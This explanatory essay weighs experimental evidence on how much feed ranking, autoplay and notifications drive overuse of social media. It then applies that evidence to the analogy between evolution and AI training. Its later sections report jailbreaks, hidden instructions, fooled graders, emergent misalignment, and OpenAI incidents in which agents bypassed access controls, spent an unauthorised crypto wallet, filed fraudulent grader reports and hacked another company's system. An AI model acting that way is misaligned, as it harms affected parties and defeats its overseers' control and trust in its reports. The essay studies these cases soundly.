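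A model combines the two results. If each lapse also strengthens the habit, ending the lapses permanently should reduce use by more than 22 minutes, because the habit would gradually fade. The model puts the long-run reduction at 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use. More than half of that reduction is extrapolation, and it depends on assumptions such as how fast habits fade. But the estimate may well be too low, because the model assumes that the limits removed every self-control problem. The estimate also rises when the economists reweight their participants to resemble American adults in general.

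*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, shows that overuse varied widely between participants. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The word "compulsive" suits that 13 per cent much better than it suits the average participant.

The 31 per cent figure compares real people with imaginary ones who have perfect self-control and use the same apps, tuned in the same way, so it does not measure exploitation's share of social media use. A removal test keeps the people as they are and changes the app. Weak self-control, like the sweet tooth in the invented town, may be necessary for the failure whether or not anyone has tuned the product.

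People also have trouble controlling themselves in activities that no company has tuned. Exercise and saving for retirement were among the five most common answers when participants said what they did too much or too little. Even the six apps in the study include web browsers, which people use for tax forms and recipes as well as for sites that companies have tuned.

Exploitation's effect on total use could also exceed the 31 per cent, because ranking can add minutes that a person endorses, and these would not appear as a self-control problem.

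### Feeds without the ranking

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment during the 2020 US election. The researchers moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to feeds that showed the newest posts first. This is a good removal test because people kept the same phones, friends and apps and lost only the ranking. They spent substantially less time on both platforms.

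*Bonsai* (2025), a paper about user-designed feeds, reports that use fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram in Meta's 2020 experiments. It describes the feeds as "semi-chronological", so the match with the election study may not be exact. If the figures are about right, people kept 80 to 90 per cent of their use without the ranking.

That remainder isn't all due to novelty. A chronological feed can still scroll endlessly, and the app can still send notifications. The posts may also reflect the ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the election study could not capture how ranking changes what people choose to post. Someone with a chronological feed still sees headlines and photos that other users shaped to do well in ranked feeds.

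Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, removed personalization more thoroughly. For a month, 2 million randomly chosen users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok received random posts, while a control group of 6 million kept the usual feed. Total time fell by 35 per cent, but the number of posts viewed fell by only 14 per cent, from 247 to about 212. These figures imply that people spent about a quarter less time on each post.

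A random feed is a harsh comparison, though, because it removes both whatever the ranking did to keep people watching and whatever it did to help them find things they wanted. A library that shelved its books at random would lose readers, but that wouldn't show that the library had been exploiting them before. David Lazer, one of the researchers on the Meta studies, similarly told Fortune (2023) that the algorithms make it easier for people "to do what they're inclined to do".

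Netflix's ranking system probably affects engagement less than its share of viewing suggests. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of viewing on Netflix starts from its recommendations, but most people who open Netflix would find something to watch anyway. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that engagement would fall by 12 per cent if Netflix recommended titles by their general popularity, and by 4 per cent if it used an older method of personalization. These estimates come from a model that was checked against a randomized experiment. The paper attributes most of the gain from recommendations to matching people with suitable titles, and less to the prominence that a recommendation gives a title.

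Aridor and his co-authors, all Netflix employees at the time, also analysed an experiment on almost 8.6 million subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix withheld every new improvement to its recommendations from the control group. The improvements raised the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21 per cent. This effect is tiny, but it came from only two months of work on a system that was already about twenty years old. Six such gains a year would add more than 1 per cent if they all lasted. Meta has claimed much faster progress. Cuthbertson (2024), in *Instagram And Facebook See Uplift From Increased AI Use*, reports that the company credited better AI with increasing time on Facebook by 8 per cent and on Instagram by 6 per cent. Meta said this when presenting its quarterly results, when it had a reason to make its spending on AI look worthwhile.

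Removing a ranking system may also have a smaller effect than introducing it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, while switching users the other way lowered it by 0.06, a drop that could be due to chance.

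One possible reason is that people keep following accounts they found through the ranking. The chronological feed still shows them those accounts' posts, so a test that removes the ranking misses part of its effect. However, the people who began with the chronological feed had mostly chosen it over X's default and may respond differently to ranking. Both estimates are also imprecise enough that the true effects could be the same size.

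Removing the ranking for longer at the same company, then called Twitter, seems to have had a larger effect. *Bonsai* cites a group of users whom Twitter had long kept on a chronological feed. By November 2021, they were receiving about 38 per cent fewer impressions a day than other users. An impression is one display of a post, so this figure can't be compared with Meta's figures for time. A chronological feed may also run out of posts, while a ranked one can add posts from accounts a person doesn't follow.

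### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A ranking system can increase use even when the company is trying to reduce it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted fewer people to stay up watching. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Users who received the boosted clips watched 14.75 per cent more late at night and 2.18 per cent more overall than the control group.

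The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the ranking system had previously shown some of these people too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them, and that the campaign supplied the missing data. The system then showed them more celebrity videos. This is blind selection, and it worked against the stated wishes of the people who ran the platform. We can't tell from this how many of the extra minutes viewers regretted, although they may plausibly have regretted watching more at three in the morning.

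A ranking system can keep people on an app without optimizing for engagement alone. Stray, Baker and Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to rearrange feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, and report that this reduced polarization without sacrificing engagement. More than 9,000 people kept the extension for at least a week. But it mostly worked with the first 50 to 100 posts or comments that each platform supplied, so the platform's selection still influenced what people saw.

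### Time that moves to another app

Fortune reported that when Meta's users lost their ranked feeds, they moved some of their time from Facebook and Instagram to TikTok, YouTube and other sites. Kalra found something similar in India, where the users who had seen the most hateful posts before the experiment cut their viewing the most and reported in a later survey that they were spending more time on other platforms.

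Switching can bias an estimate in either direction, depending on what the researchers count. Suppose that someone spends an hour a day on each of two ranked apps. Without its ranking, app A would lose 12 minutes, and 7 of these would go to app B. The same would happen in reverse if only app B lost its ranking. If the effects simply add up, the totals are:

| | Minutes on app A | Minutes on app B | Total |
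|---|---|---|---|
| Both ranked | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Only B ranked | 48 | 67 | 115 |
| Neither ranked | 55 | 55 | 110 |

If a trial removes the ranking from app A and measures only that app, time spent falls by 20 per cent. If it measures both apps, total time falls by 4 per cent. Removing the ranking from both would reduce this person's total by 8 per cent. The first figure is too high because it includes minutes that moved to app B. The second is too low because app B still had a ranking that attracted those minutes. This is a mild form of overdetermination, since each ranked app can partly replace the other.

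So the 20 per cent figure for Facebook probably overstates how much ranking adds to people's total screen time, if many of the lost minutes went to other ranked apps. Researchers would need to remove the ranking from several competing apps at once to correct the estimate, which no single company can do.

### Autoplay, notifications and endless scrolling

Companies can also hold attention with features unrelated to the order of posts. Autoplay is the easiest to remove because Netflix lets people switch it off. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) describes a trial with 76 American subscribers, half of whom turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. Those who turned it off watched 21 minutes a day less than the control group, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter. Before the trial, participants watched about 50 minutes a day.

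Both groups watched more per day than before the trial, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix. The 21-minute reduction, which looks implausibly large for a setting that saves people from pressing a button, is how much less daily viewing rose among people without autoplay. The result for sessions is more convincing because the control group's sessions stayed about the same length while the other group's became shorter. With 38 people in each group, though, a few unusual fortnights could change the result considerably.

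It's also debatable whether autoplay counts as exploitation. Like frozen French fries, it saves people a little effort, and they then consume more. About half of those who had turned it off planned to turn it back on, one because it saved getting out of a comfortable bed to find the remote. About a third planned to leave it off, some because pressing a button made them notice how many episodes they had watched. To settle this, we would need to know whether Netflix would have kept autoplay if it had saved people effort without lengthening their sessions.

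In their policy brief, Allcott and his co-authors suggest distinguishing harmful features from merely enjoyable ones by asking whether users would choose the feature in advance. By this standard, autoplay would be a convenience for about half of these viewers and part of a failure for about a third. This is complicated by the participants' earlier answers. Everyone in the trial had autoplay on, but 62 per cent had said they did not like content to play automatically.

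Notifications are harder to judge from public evidence. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) reanalyses a week-long Netflix experiment on about 2,000 members, in which messages to their phones increased viewing. But the paper's purpose was to demonstrate a statistical method, using a type of message that Netflix already knew to be effective. People may also simply learn from a message that a show they were waiting for has arrived, which makes the message more like an advertisement listing prices than a close-up of melting chocolate.

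Endless scrolling loads new posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page. *Can't Stop* (2026) cites evidence that this design substantially extends screen time, but it studies obstacles that become harder to ignore the longer someone scrolls. Such obstacles may be useful, but they can't show how much time endless scrolling had added, because they could reduce the use of almost anything, even a dictionary that nobody had designed to hold attention. A removal test would give some people the same posts in the same order, but divided into pages.

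*WatchLens* (2026) comes closer to isolating one feature of a video app. Thirty students used an experimental app for four days. The method for recommending videos beside the one they were watching changed, while the main feed, the supply of videos and the app's design stayed the same. Recommending similar videos made sessions longer. But a system can choose similar videos without learning what keeps people watching, so a plain list of related videos could also lengthen sessions in an app that nobody had tuned for engagement.

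### Television before personalized feeds

In the mid-2000s, before ranked feeds were common, Americans aged 15 and over watched television for about two and a half hours a day, according to the government's time-use survey. Participants in the 2020 addiction experiment spent about as long on the six apps: 48 minutes was 31 per cent of their daily use, which puts the total at about 155 minutes. A screen can therefore occupy people for hours every day without a system that learns each viewer's tastes.

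The two figures are similar partly by coincidence. The participants used social media more than many Americans did, and people in 2020 still watched television too. The survey also counted television only when it was someone's main activity, while the phone software recorded every minute an app was in use. So we can't work out the medium's share by subtracting one figure from the other.

Television involved exploitation too, since networks chose whatever held viewers. They tested pilot episodes on audiences, cancelled shows with poor ratings and put new programmes between popular ones so that viewers would keep watching. Writers ended episodes on cliffhangers, as serial novelists had done in the nineteenth century.

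However, television's tuning was much coarser. A network broadcast the same programme to millions of people and learned the size of its audience, often too late to change the next episode. A ranked feed can respond within the same session when one person hesitates over one video. Television hours are therefore a baseline for a medium that was tuned slowly and to its audience as a whole. They are probably higher than they would have been if nobody had measured audiences. How much higher is unknown, because commercial television had a reason to measure its audience from the beginning.

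### Other people's feeds

Someone may stay on an app she dislikes because her friends are there. Allcott and colleagues discuss work by Leonardo Bursztyn and his co-authors, who found that social media appears to benefit its users when each user is considered separately. But staying off an app can leave a person out, and when the researchers counted this harm to non-users, the overall effect on welfare became negative. For example, a student might want $50 to leave Instagram while her friends stay, yet be willing to pay $10 for all of them to leave together. Bursztyn and his co-authors call this a collective trap.

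The usual trials miss this pressure because they change one person's feed and leave her friends' feeds alone. Suppose that removing the ranking from her feed reduces her use by 20 per cent, and that every 10 per cent reduction in her friends' use reduces hers by a further 4 per cent. If everyone lost the ranking, the total reduction *x* would satisfy

*x* = 20 + 0.4*x*

which gives about 33 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how an individual trial can miss a substantial part of the effect. The model behind the 31 per cent estimate of overuse has the same gap, as Allcott and colleagues acknowledge, since it doesn't include the effect of one person's use on another's.

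A collective trap can arise without an exploiter. If students arrange all their parties on an app with a plain chronological feed, anyone who leaves the app will miss the parties. The pressure to stay counts as exploitation only to the extent that ranking or other tuning increased everyone's use in the first place.

New laws could provide better evidence because they can change the apps for a whole group of friends at once. A New York law passed in 2024 prohibits platforms from showing ranked feeds to people under 18 without parental consent. If platforms comply, the law will provide a removal test that covers competing apps and most of a teenager's friends, although parents who refuse consent may differ from those who give it. Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, also passed in 2024, removes the apps themselves, so it has the same limitation as Norway's ban on slot machines.

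### What a jury decided

Allcott and colleagues report that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million in damages. The case, *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.*, was the first of thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction to reach trial. Unlike the Philadelphia court that rejected the suit against food companies, this jury accepted that the defendants had helped cause one person's harm.

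California law requires negligence to be a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, which means it must contribute more than trivially but need not be the main cause. The jury could therefore find for the plaintiff whether design had caused most of her harm or a modest part of it. Like the Philadelphia ruling, the verdict concerned one person, not the population.

### How much overuse comes from ranking

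The removal tests measure how much time ranking adds, and the addiction experiment measures how much time people would rather cut. To find exploitation's share of the failure, we need to know how many of the minutes ranking adds are ones people would rather cut. No study has measured this overlap, but the two totals put some limits on it.

If the 31 per cent estimate applies to Facebook, 31 of every 100 minutes spent there are overuse, and if the 2020 figure applies, ranking adds 20 of the 100. Ranking could cause none of the overuse, if people endorse all 20 of those minutes, or as much as 65 per cent of it (20 of the 31 minutes), if they regret them all. The same calculation for Instagram, where ranking adds 10 minutes, gives a range of 0 to 32 per cent. These limits assume that removing the ranking would not increase the time people spend on things they endorse.

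The true share is unlikely to be at the bottom of these ranges. Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American users for *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*. Users said recommendations and autoplay were the main features that made them feel less in control, while search and playlists made them feel more in control. This suggests that regret is more common among the minutes that ranking adds than among the rest. If it were equally common, ranking would cause 20 per cent of the overuse on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. A reasonable range is therefore 20 to 65 per cent for Facebook and 10 to 32 per cent for Instagram.

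Even these ranges are rough, because they combine results from different people and apply an average for six apps to each platform. They also leave out several factors. Minutes that moved to other apps make the effect of ranking look larger than it is, while friends' feeds, posts written for ranked audiences and habits that outlast the ranking make it look smaller. Autoplay, notifications and endless scrolling would add to exploitation's share, but nobody has measured their combined effect on social media. TikTok depends more heavily on recommendations than Facebook did in 2020, so Kalra's 35 per cent may be a better guide to how much time ranking adds there. That is more than the 31 per cent estimated for overuse, so ranking could account for all of TikTok's overuse.

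Researchers could narrow the range with a factorial trial that randomizes whether people get a ranked or chronological feed and whether they get the tool for limiting their own use. If the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day for people with ranked feeds and 15 minutes for those with chronological feeds, ranking would account for about a third of the overuse that the tool can prevent.

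## What each answer implies for the analogy between evolution and AI training

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that nobody should build AI systems far more capable than people. Its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", compares AI training with human evolution. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the comparison is a warning against the intuition that developers will get friendly AIs if they keep selecting AIs that give friendly responses.

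What the comparison shows about AI depends partly on why human drives went wrong.

### The argument, premise by premise

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller version of the biology. Their argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes.
2. It kept whichever mechanisms were easiest to find. Squirrels hoard nuts because they have an urge to, and probably without any idea that the nuts will feed them in winter.
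3. Human drives came apart from fitness once people were clever enough to invent new options.
4. AI training is similar. Its main method, gradient descent, makes many small changes to the numbers inside a model, keeping whatever improves the model's score, and developers don't know what mechanisms this produces.
5. A very capable AI will therefore probably pursue things that merely accompanied good scores in training, and these will come apart from what its developers wanted once it has new options.

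They think a mild version has already happened. Training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and the models seem to have acquired something like an urge to flatter, which can seriously harm a user who is close to psychosis.

The book's case rests only partly on evolution. It also argues that developers would find unintended drives hard to detect and remove, and that some might appear only after an AI had reflected on its own goals or built other AIs.

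The split between exploitation and novelty matters mainly for the third step, for which Yudkowsky and Soares give different kinds of examples. One of the book's examples is the artificial sweetener sucralose. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* explains that evolution "wanted" people to eat energy-rich food and gave them a liking for sweetness, and people then found something sweet that provides no energy. This is self-directed search. But on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares illustrates the same step with fast food, Oreos and Doritos, which he says "we" were able to invent. The people who developed Doritos are mostly not the people who overeat them. If people eat too many because of the tuning, the example shows one party exploiting another's drives, which is quite different from an AI finding new options for itself.

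The review also objects that making people eat energy-dense food wasn't evolution's objective. This seems right, since a well-fed person who switches from sugared soda to diet soda may become healthier without having fewer children. Sucralose shows that a sweet taste no longer guarantees energy, but not that fitness has fallen.

### Matching the parts

| In human evolution | In AI | Where the match is loose |
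|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Developers choose what to reward |
| Inclusive genetic fitness | What the developers want | Developers reward a score, which may differ from what they want |
| Ancestral conditions | Training data and practice tasks | Developers can add more |
| Evolved drives | Tendencies that training leaves in a model, such as flattery | Developers can retrain the model |
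| Modern life | Deployment, when people use the finished system | People go on learning all their lives |
| Exploiters | People searching for inputs that misdirect the system | An attacker can try thousands of inputs in a day |
| Self-directed search | A system finding its own ways to satisfy its tendencies | An AI may have very different options from a person |

The novelty of modern life corresponds to what AI researchers call distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it is used in later. Exploitation corresponds to adversarial pressure, in which some party searches for inputs that make a system act against its intended purpose.

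The second row limits which human cases are relevant. This analogy uses fitness as the measure of success, and of the three main cases only low fertility clearly lowers it. Knowing exploitation's share of obesity or compulsive media use therefore tells us little about how far humans have departed from what selection favoured, unless we treat something narrower, such as good nutrition, as the training goal.

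### If novelty caused most of the failures

The jewel beetles show that a drive can fail without an exploiter, but a beetle has few options and can't reason about them. If novelty also caused most of the human failures, then drives can fail this way even in a species that can understand what it is doing. Someone can know what a diet of cheap, calorie-dense food will do to him and eat it anyway. For AI, this would suggest that ordinary distribution shift can be enough to make behaviour diverge from the training goal. A developer could keep out every hostile user and still see the system misbehave in a situation that training hadn't covered.

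OpenAI expects some failures of this kind. It writes on its alignment blog that "unknown unknowns" appear only once models are exposed to the full range of real-world use, and it describes a way to find them by checking users' reactions for signs that a model has failed. This should help with failures that leave such signs and that developers still have time to correct.

If novelty causes most modern human maladaptation, that would show that evolved drives can fail in a new environment, but not that they are likely to. Novelty's share is calculated only from the failures we chose to study, such as obesity, low fertility and compulsive media use, so it doesn't measure what proportion of drives fail. Thirst, pain and the fear of falling still do roughly what they evolved to do, even in modern cities.

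### If exploiters caused most of them

If most of the failures would disappear if nobody tuned products to exploit human drives, human maladaptation would mainly be evidence about adversarial pressure. Our drives would have worked fairly well even with supermarkets and smartphones until somebody searched for their weak points. Oreos and Doritos would then give little support to the third step of the argument, and we would have less reason to worry about a capable AI system that nobody was trying to misdirect.

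This would do little to reassure a company whose system is open to the public. People write prompts that get a model to ignore its rules ("jailbreaks") and hide instructions in web pages and emails for AI agents to read. They can also learn what works faster than a food company, which may wait months for sales figures. But developers can retrain a model in weeks, while natural selection would need many generations to change the human appetite.

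Adversarial pressure can also arise inside training. Developers often use one AI model to grade another's work. Training then shifts the second model toward answers that earn higher grades, much as selection shaped the cuckoo's call because warblers responded to it. The grader is in the warbler's position, so evidence about exploiters would matter even for a system that had never encountered a hostile user, but as a warning about how easily graders can be fooled.

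### If exploiters needed novelty

Tuned recipes may do most of their harm where food is already cheap and dense. An AI system could have a similar pattern of failures. These invented figures give the number of failures per 10,000 tasks:

| | No attacker | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar task | 1 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar task | 4 | 50 |

A developer who tests the system on unfamiliar tasks without attackers will see 4 failures, and one who tests it with attackers but only on familiar tasks will see 1. Neither will see the 50 failures that occur when attackers and unfamiliar tasks are combined.

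Blocking every attacker would prevent most of the 50 cases, as would further training that made every task familiar. Developers need both defences because they can't stop every attacker or foresee every task.

The share of failures due to attackers also wouldn't predict the risk of failure. If attackers interfere with one in 100 unfamiliar tasks, the system fails about 4.5 times per 10,000, and attackers account for about 10 per cent of the failures. If they interfere with half the tasks, the same system fails 27 times per 10,000, and they account for 85 per cent. For both AI and human appetite, the share depends on how many exploiters were present where it was measured.

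### If people did it themselves

If most human failures came from people searching for ways to satisfy their own desires, the analogy would be closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares intend. An intelligent agent would have found ways to satisfy its proxies that no longer served the purpose selection favoured them for, and greater intelligence would have made this easier. For example, a researcher reportedly discovered by accident in 1976 that sucralose was sweet, but people bought it because they wanted sweetness without calories.

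The two obvious defences would then do little. Screening out hostile users wouldn't help if no user was involved, and training on more situations would help only if it covered options the system had yet to invent. Testing is also difficult because developers can't safely give a system a real opportunity to seize power, and a capable system might recognise a fake one.

A couple who use contraception depart only from what selection favoured, which harms nobody, because selection has no wishes. In AI training, developers and the public take the place of selection, and a system that achieves its own goals could harm them a great deal.

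The fertility evidence supports this answer less well than the common example of condoms suggests. Births fell in France long before modern contraceptives existed, and changes in how many children people want seem to explain more of the later declines than new contraceptives do. If people want fewer children because children have become expensive, low fertility is mostly a case of novelty, and contraceptives mainly made it easier for people to have the smaller families they already wanted.

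### Was fitness ever the target?

The first step of the argument assumes that selection had a single target. Sotala (2023), in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, replies that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't the target. He imagines breeding peppered moths for paleness. Each copy of the gene variant for paleness leaves 45 copies in the next generation, while each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. These numbers are the variants' fitness, but he was selecting for paleness. In nature, the favoured trait can also change. Soot in English cities once favoured dark moths, and cleaner air later favoured pale ones.

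On this view, selection gave people a mixture of desires, including desires to have sex, have children and look after them, and people still act on these desires. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which only 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted them. He also points out that foragers limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide. An AI trained towards one constant goal might therefore stay closer to its goal than humans did to theirs.

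A commenter called leogao, replying under the essay, accepts most of the biology but not the conclusion. Selection favoured dark moths because they survived better on sooty walls, so survival and reproduction explain why the favoured colour changed. AI training can also have shifting targets. When a program learns Go by playing other programs, a tactic may win early on but stop winning once opponents have learned to counter it. Leogao's main point is that old drives with new consequences are enough for the argument to hold.

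Sotala then accepts the weak claim that behaviour trained in one context may stop serving its purpose in another, but does not accept the strong claim that human history shows the departure will be extreme. The Swedish records, in which smaller families left fewer descendants, support the weak claim. But most people still have or want children, so human history is poor evidence for the strong one.

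### How different is training?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the mapping between evolution and AI training is wrong. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities could suddenly leap ahead while its good behaviour failed to keep up. Pope says that evolution shaped genomes, and each human brain then learned from scratch, making perhaps 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. On his account, modern humans are therefore a new training run on new data, not minds trained on the savannah and then deployed in the modern world.

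Pope argues that a developer could repeat evolution's failure only by creating an inner learner whose training objective didn't mention human values, giving it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised. He compares this to using landmines as hubcaps. According to a summary of his earlier essay, *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he also notes that evolution couldn't punish a desire for ice cream before ice cream existed, but developers can punish an AI's bad behaviour.

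Pope's objection is largely right about people, but it doesn't fit the jewel beetle. A male's attraction to large, brown, shiny things presumably owes little to learning, so selection had already trained him before he met his first bottle. The beetle is the animal that best fits the analogy between evolution and AI training, but it tells us the least about capable systems because it can't invent anything.

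Developers' ability to punish bad behaviour is an advantage over evolution, but they can use it only on behaviour that appears in training and that they notice. They cannot punish the use of an option that no AI has yet discovered, just as evolution could not select against overeating ice cream before ice cream existed.

Selective breeding may be a better analogy for AI training than natural selection is, because breeders choose both the animals' surroundings and which animals reproduce. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses the example of dogs, which people bred to get on with humans. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding, because it adjusts all of a model's parameters directly, while a breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear.

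In *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue by Zack Davis, the optimist also argues that selective breeding basically works. The pessimist answers that when people bred the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. The optimist thinks a careful breeder could have foreseen this. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir avoided the problem by selecting whole groups of hens for their combined output. So a bad choice of what to reward can be corrected, at least when the harm is as easy to see as aggression among hens.

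The optimist also argues that evolution supplied very sparse guidance, while developers can train a model on billions of examples of what they want. The pessimist replies that developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for seeming good to them.

### Did humans fail at all?

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, denies that evolution failed to align humans. Measured by the number of copies of a species' genes, humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical great ape. He adds that if intelligence often made species stop reproducing, we should expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species, such as intelligent dinosaurs, but none have been found.

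Several commenters object to Cannell's measure. Selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. A gene that makes its carriers breed slightly more than others but reduces everyone's reproduction will spread, even if it eventually drives the species to extinction. By this relative measure, people who could have more children and knowingly choose not to are failing, however many humans there are. Cannell replies that, by the same measure, a gene would be maximally successful if it spread to every member of a species while reducing the population from a million to ten.

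Both measures are legitimate, but they describe different things. The human population grew largely because fewer children died, and it can be enormous even if people's drives no longer lead them to have as many descendants as they could. Cannell's numbers are good evidence that imperfect proxies need not end in disaster. His point about ruins is weaker, because a city would hardly survive 66 million years in recognisable form.

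### A designer instead of evolution

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes distinguishes an inner algorithm, which acts in the world, from an outer algorithm, which edits the inner one. In human evolution, the inner algorithm is the brain and the outer one is natural selection. Byrnes expects programmers to write something like the brain's learning algorithm themselves. The genome would then correspond to their code, and a person's lifetime of learning would correspond to the AI's training.

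He has since illustrated this with an imaginary designer called Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them pain so they avoid injury, and a sweetness detector so they eat sugary food. After testing them on the savannah, she leaves them alone. They later invent cola and explore video-game worlds without leaving the house. Some take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them.

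Byrnes's comparison replaces the analogy with evolution but keeps much of its conclusion, since even a thoughtful designer like Ev would be surprised by what her creatures came to want. It is more hopeful in one respect, because Ev could have designed better drives, and programmers can study how to do so. Its weak point is that Ev walks away, when many of the surprises might have been small if she had watched and made corrections. Byrnes answers that some AIs will probably end up acting without detailed human approval.

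### Which objections depend on the split

Pope's and Byrnes's main objections don't depend on what caused the human failures, because they concern the inference from humans to AI, which could fail if AI training differs from evolution in ways that matter. Cannell's objection doesn't depend on the cause either, because if humans haven't failed by evolution's measure, there is no failure of fitness to divide between exploitation and novelty.

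Sotala's point about the target of selection also does not depend on the split, but his doubts about the strong claim do. Those doubts are stronger if exploiters caused most of the departure from fitness, because human drives would then have produced results closer to their old ones if no one had exploited them. If self-directed search caused most of it, the doubts are weaker, because the departure might then grow as the agent becomes more capable.

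The same goes for Pope's point that developers can punish bad behaviour. Broad testing can expose failures caused by ordinary new conditions. But attackers keep searching for failures after testing ends, and a more capable system may find options the tests didn't include.

### AI evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, supports the claim that AI training can generalize wrongly without adversarial pressure. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. They then asked the model eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, for example saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. When the training requests said that the insecure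 code was for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. Nobody had to search for a trick question to get the misaligned answers. But the training had rewarded bad behaviour, so the result doesn't show good training going wrong. The human parallel is also doubtful, since learning one bad habit doesn't usually change a person's character so widely.

Adversarial search can make a much larger difference. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. A system that withstands a fixed list of attacks can therefore still fail when somebody searches for its particular weaknesses.

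OpenAI's incident reports come from less controlled conditions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its models misbehaving. In the cases she describes in detail, there is no sign of an outside party steering the model:

- When a government website blocked its request, an agent found a way round the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.
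- An agent came across a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and spent money from it to complete a task, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".
- A model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of what it had found.

Two better-known incidents seem to belong in the same group. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*, says that an agent acting autonomously hacked a system belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

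The hospital and wallet cases look most like self-directed search, because the agents found their own ways to finish a task. But we can't tell from the reports what share of AI failures involve attackers. OpenAI's list covers models acting against their developers' wishes, and the company might record successful attacks by outsiders elsewhere.

Training may also have taught some of this behaviour directly. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks automated graders probably rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating that the graders had failed to notice. In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the agent's responses as correct. If Bengio is right, the agents were doing what training had rewarded, and the fault lay with graders that, like reed warblers, were easily fooled. "You Don't Get What You Train For" would then be misleading, because OpenAI would have got what it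 trained for without realising what that was.

OpenAI says it paused internal use of a long-running model after a series of incidents and turned the failures into new tests. This response also supports Pope's view that developers have advantages over evolution.

### What the analogy cannot give

We can't work out how likely an AI system is to fail from the split between exploitation and novelty in humans. If we knew that novelty caused 70 per cent of some human failure, we would know more about what caused that failure, but not how often such failures happen. To estimate that from evolution, we would need to look at many species that had developed technology and count how many had departed badly from what selection favoured, but we have only one. As Cannell acknowledges, we also couldn't have observed our own species failing completely, because we wouldn't be here.

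The analogy also can't predict which proxies a particular system will acquire or how much harm they will do. People's departures from fitness may be as mild as having small families and eating a lot of ice cream. An AI's departure could be just as mild or far worse, depending on what it pursued and how much power it had.

Researchers can get better evidence about present AI systems by experiment. They can run copies of the same model on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, with and without attackers, and so fill in all four cells of the table, which nobody can do for a country's obesity. But these experiments can't include the options that worry Yudkowsky and Soares most, which only a far more capable system would discover.
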